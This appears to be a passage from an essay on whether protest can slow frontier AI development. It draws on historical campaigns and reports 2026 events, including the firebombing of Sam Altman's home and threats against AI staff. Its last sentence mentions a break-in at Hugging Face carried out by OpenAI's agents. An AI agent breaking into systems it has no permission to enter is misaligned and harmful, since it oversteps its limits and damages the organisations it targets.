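Influence in the other direction is easier to see. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reported that AI researchers were among the demonstrators at Anthropic on 19 November. Protesters can quote Hubinger's 10% on a placard, and an AI company can hardly call them hysterical when its own head of alignment research agrees with them about the risk. Protesters at Livermore had to bring in outside experts to say that the work was dangerous, and the laboratory could then dispute the experts' figures.

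Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he loved his research. He changed his mind when the release of ChatGPT showed him how far the technology had come. One of the weapons scientists Gusterson wrote about had a similar experience when he watched a bomb explode. Both men had already heard the arguments. If other researchers are like them, a frightening test result will do more to change their minds than a protest, though protesters may affect what researchers decide to do once they are frightened.

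### The case for staying

Bengio's letter of 8 October asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He granted that they had "real reasons to continue", mainly the information and resources they could use to change things from within. But he argued that safety work at the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship.

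Some evidence supports the employees. Transformer reports that safety researchers inside the labs have won large amounts of computing power for research on controlling AI, and are quick to criticise companies whose safeguards they find inadequate. If they all left, less worried people would presumably take over their work. Ray Kidder of Livermore is a partial precedent. In 1993 he helped to defeat the last planned nuclear tests, and people took his argument seriously because he knew the weapons from his work at the lab. The precedent is only partial because he had retired by then and had less to lose.

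Suppose a safety team finds a flaw that gives a model a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a partial fix cuts that chance to 1%. The team has halved the risk if the company would have released the model anyway, but has raised it from zero to 1% if the company would otherwise have held the model back. Whether the team makes the world safer therefore depends on what the company would have done without it, which outsiders can't observe and employees may judge too generously.

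Bengio isn't a neutral judge either. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build safer AI, and his letter says it needs "people like you". But LawZero also makes his appeal more practical than most. In 1983 the leaflet writers in Silicon Valley had no jobs to offer engineers who wanted to stop making weapons, whereas Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. AI researchers can also describe most of their work on a résumé, and other companies will compete to hire them, so resignations should be more common than at Livermore. But a resignation does very little to slow AI down if the researcher moves to another frontier lab.

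Coxon gave a less flattering explanation of why people stay. He described, in a passage that Bengio quotes, an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which colleagues accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own part of it safe. People who feel that way already agree with the protesters about the danger, but they need a reason to think that refusing to take part would make a difference.

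### The race argument

Supporters of weapons research used to say that if Livermore stopped, the Soviet Union would not. AI companies say the same about one another and about China. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, because every lab might benefit from a slowdown, but a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of two labs values a joint pause at 10 and a continued race at 4. If only one pauses, it gets 1 and the other gets 12. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 4. Protests that lower a racing lab's payoff by 1 leave it with 11 or 3, still more than the 10 or 1 it would get by pausing. They would have to lower the payoff by more than 3 to make pausing the better choice in every case. But if the labs sign an agreement and can check that both are keeping it, cheating by either one restarts the race,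 so each chooses between 10 for pausing and 4 for racing.

Events in 2026 mostly support this picture. When Anthropic held out against the Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity dangers, while Anthropic said its own most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed its safeguards. OpenAI was therefore willing to slow down alone but not to drop out, and by 28 August it was training a much more powerful model.

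The argument's weak point is that the winner gets 12 only if it can control what it has built. If nobody can, winning is worth no more than losing, and a lab that believed this would have no reason to race. Most of the labs avoid this conclusion by assuming that they would handle the technology better than their rivals, which can't be true of all of them. Bengio rejects the argument for this reason, and says that neither the United States nor China is prepared to build such AI safely.

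The race between American companies and the race with China also need different remedies. Congress could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with one law, so none of them would have to trust the others. Only an agreement between governments could address the race with China. The United States proposed international control of the bomb in 1946, and the plan failed within a year, though the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on limits. However, other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion with seismometers, while there is no comparably simple way to tell what a data centre is training.

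### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

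Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the gate of the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Guards put out the fire, The Decoder reported. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who had then allegedly gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that after the attack Altman published a photograph of his husband and small child, hoping that it "might dissuade the next person".

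Several threats followed. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that on 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and police didn't arrest him. That month another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a less serious threat, in which a man told Claude in November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers had annoyed him.

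The protest groups condemned the attack on Altman's house. PauseAI said that the suspect had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them openly calling for violence. In December he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there when told it would. In a statement printed by Common Dreams, it called the attack "wholly inconsistent with our values". Fortune (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, also condemned the attack.

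Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups critically, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology. Both have a point. Someone who expects everyone to die soon may conclude that almost anything is justified, but if the danger is real, nobody can warn about it without running this risk. Lab executives have given similar warnings.

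Judging by the animal research record, further attacks will probably do little to slow the work. Only one of the four Californian scientists described earlier gave up a line of research, and an AI company can afford far better security than a professor. The attacks would probably do more damage to the protesters' own cause. AI employees are now unusually open in criticising their companies, and a few more firebombings could make them as guarded as the animal researchers whom Arluke studied. Ellis and colleagues found executives already reconsidering how they talk about their products. If executives stop admitting the dangers, protesters will lose some of their best evidence.

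The companies would also watch their critics more closely. Krištopaitytė reported in September that Anthropic was developing a system to track anti-AI activism. Lawful protesters would have good reason to dislike this, but it would be surprising if the company ignored them after the events of April.

Public blame is harder to predict. A peaceful group can gain from the contrast with a violent one only if people can tell them apart, and the names PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse. But unlike SHAC, neither group has published executives' addresses or listed targets for others to attack, so prosecutors would have much less to use against their organisers.

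### The danger of choosing cases that fit

Harrison, who studied the European campaign against genetically modified crops, also compared AI with several other technologies that governments or researchers had restrained. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued that societies almost never manage to hold back technologies as broadly useful as electricity. Harrison answered that AI should be compared with technologies driven by similar commercial and strategic forces and subject to similar reasons for restraint, and that protesters had influenced several of these.

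For each case, Harrison estimated how much the protests had raised the probability of the outcome. The estimates were 20 to 40 percentage points for Reagan's shift on nuclear arms, 30 to 50 for Europe's halt on modified crops, and only 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision in the 1960s not to build a bomb. The ranges reflect the uncertainty, but Harrison acknowledged spending only a few hours on each case, so they are best read as one informed person's guesses.

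Harrison picked cases in which somebody had held a technology back and protesters might have helped. Such cases can show that protest sometimes contributes, but not how often. Suppose campaigners had opposed 100 technologies and governments had restricted seven. A study of those seven would find protesters involved every time, although 93% of the campaigns had failed. Estimating the odds would require a list of campaigns chosen without regard to their results. It would include the attempts to convert Livermore to civilian work and to close Huntingdon, and probably many small pickets that no historian has written about. Even the Livermore and Huntingdon campaigns are unusual, because they were large enough to be remembered.

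Some of these cases also resemble AI less than they seem to. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and DuPont, a leading producer, came to support an international agreement. OpenAI has no substitute for frontier models that would let it do the same. Sweden gave up its weapons programme without having to persuade a rival to give up its own. The two cancelled climate-cooling experiments that Harrison described were university projects with little money at stake, and Harrison noted that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than large companies.

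AI has also changed since Harrison wrote in 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $5 billion. In 2026 it was targeting a valuation up to 400 times as high, so its owners have far more to lose from a pause. But Harrison also thought that AI had not yet had a "warning shot", an event that shows the public how dangerous a technology can be. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out, could count as one.
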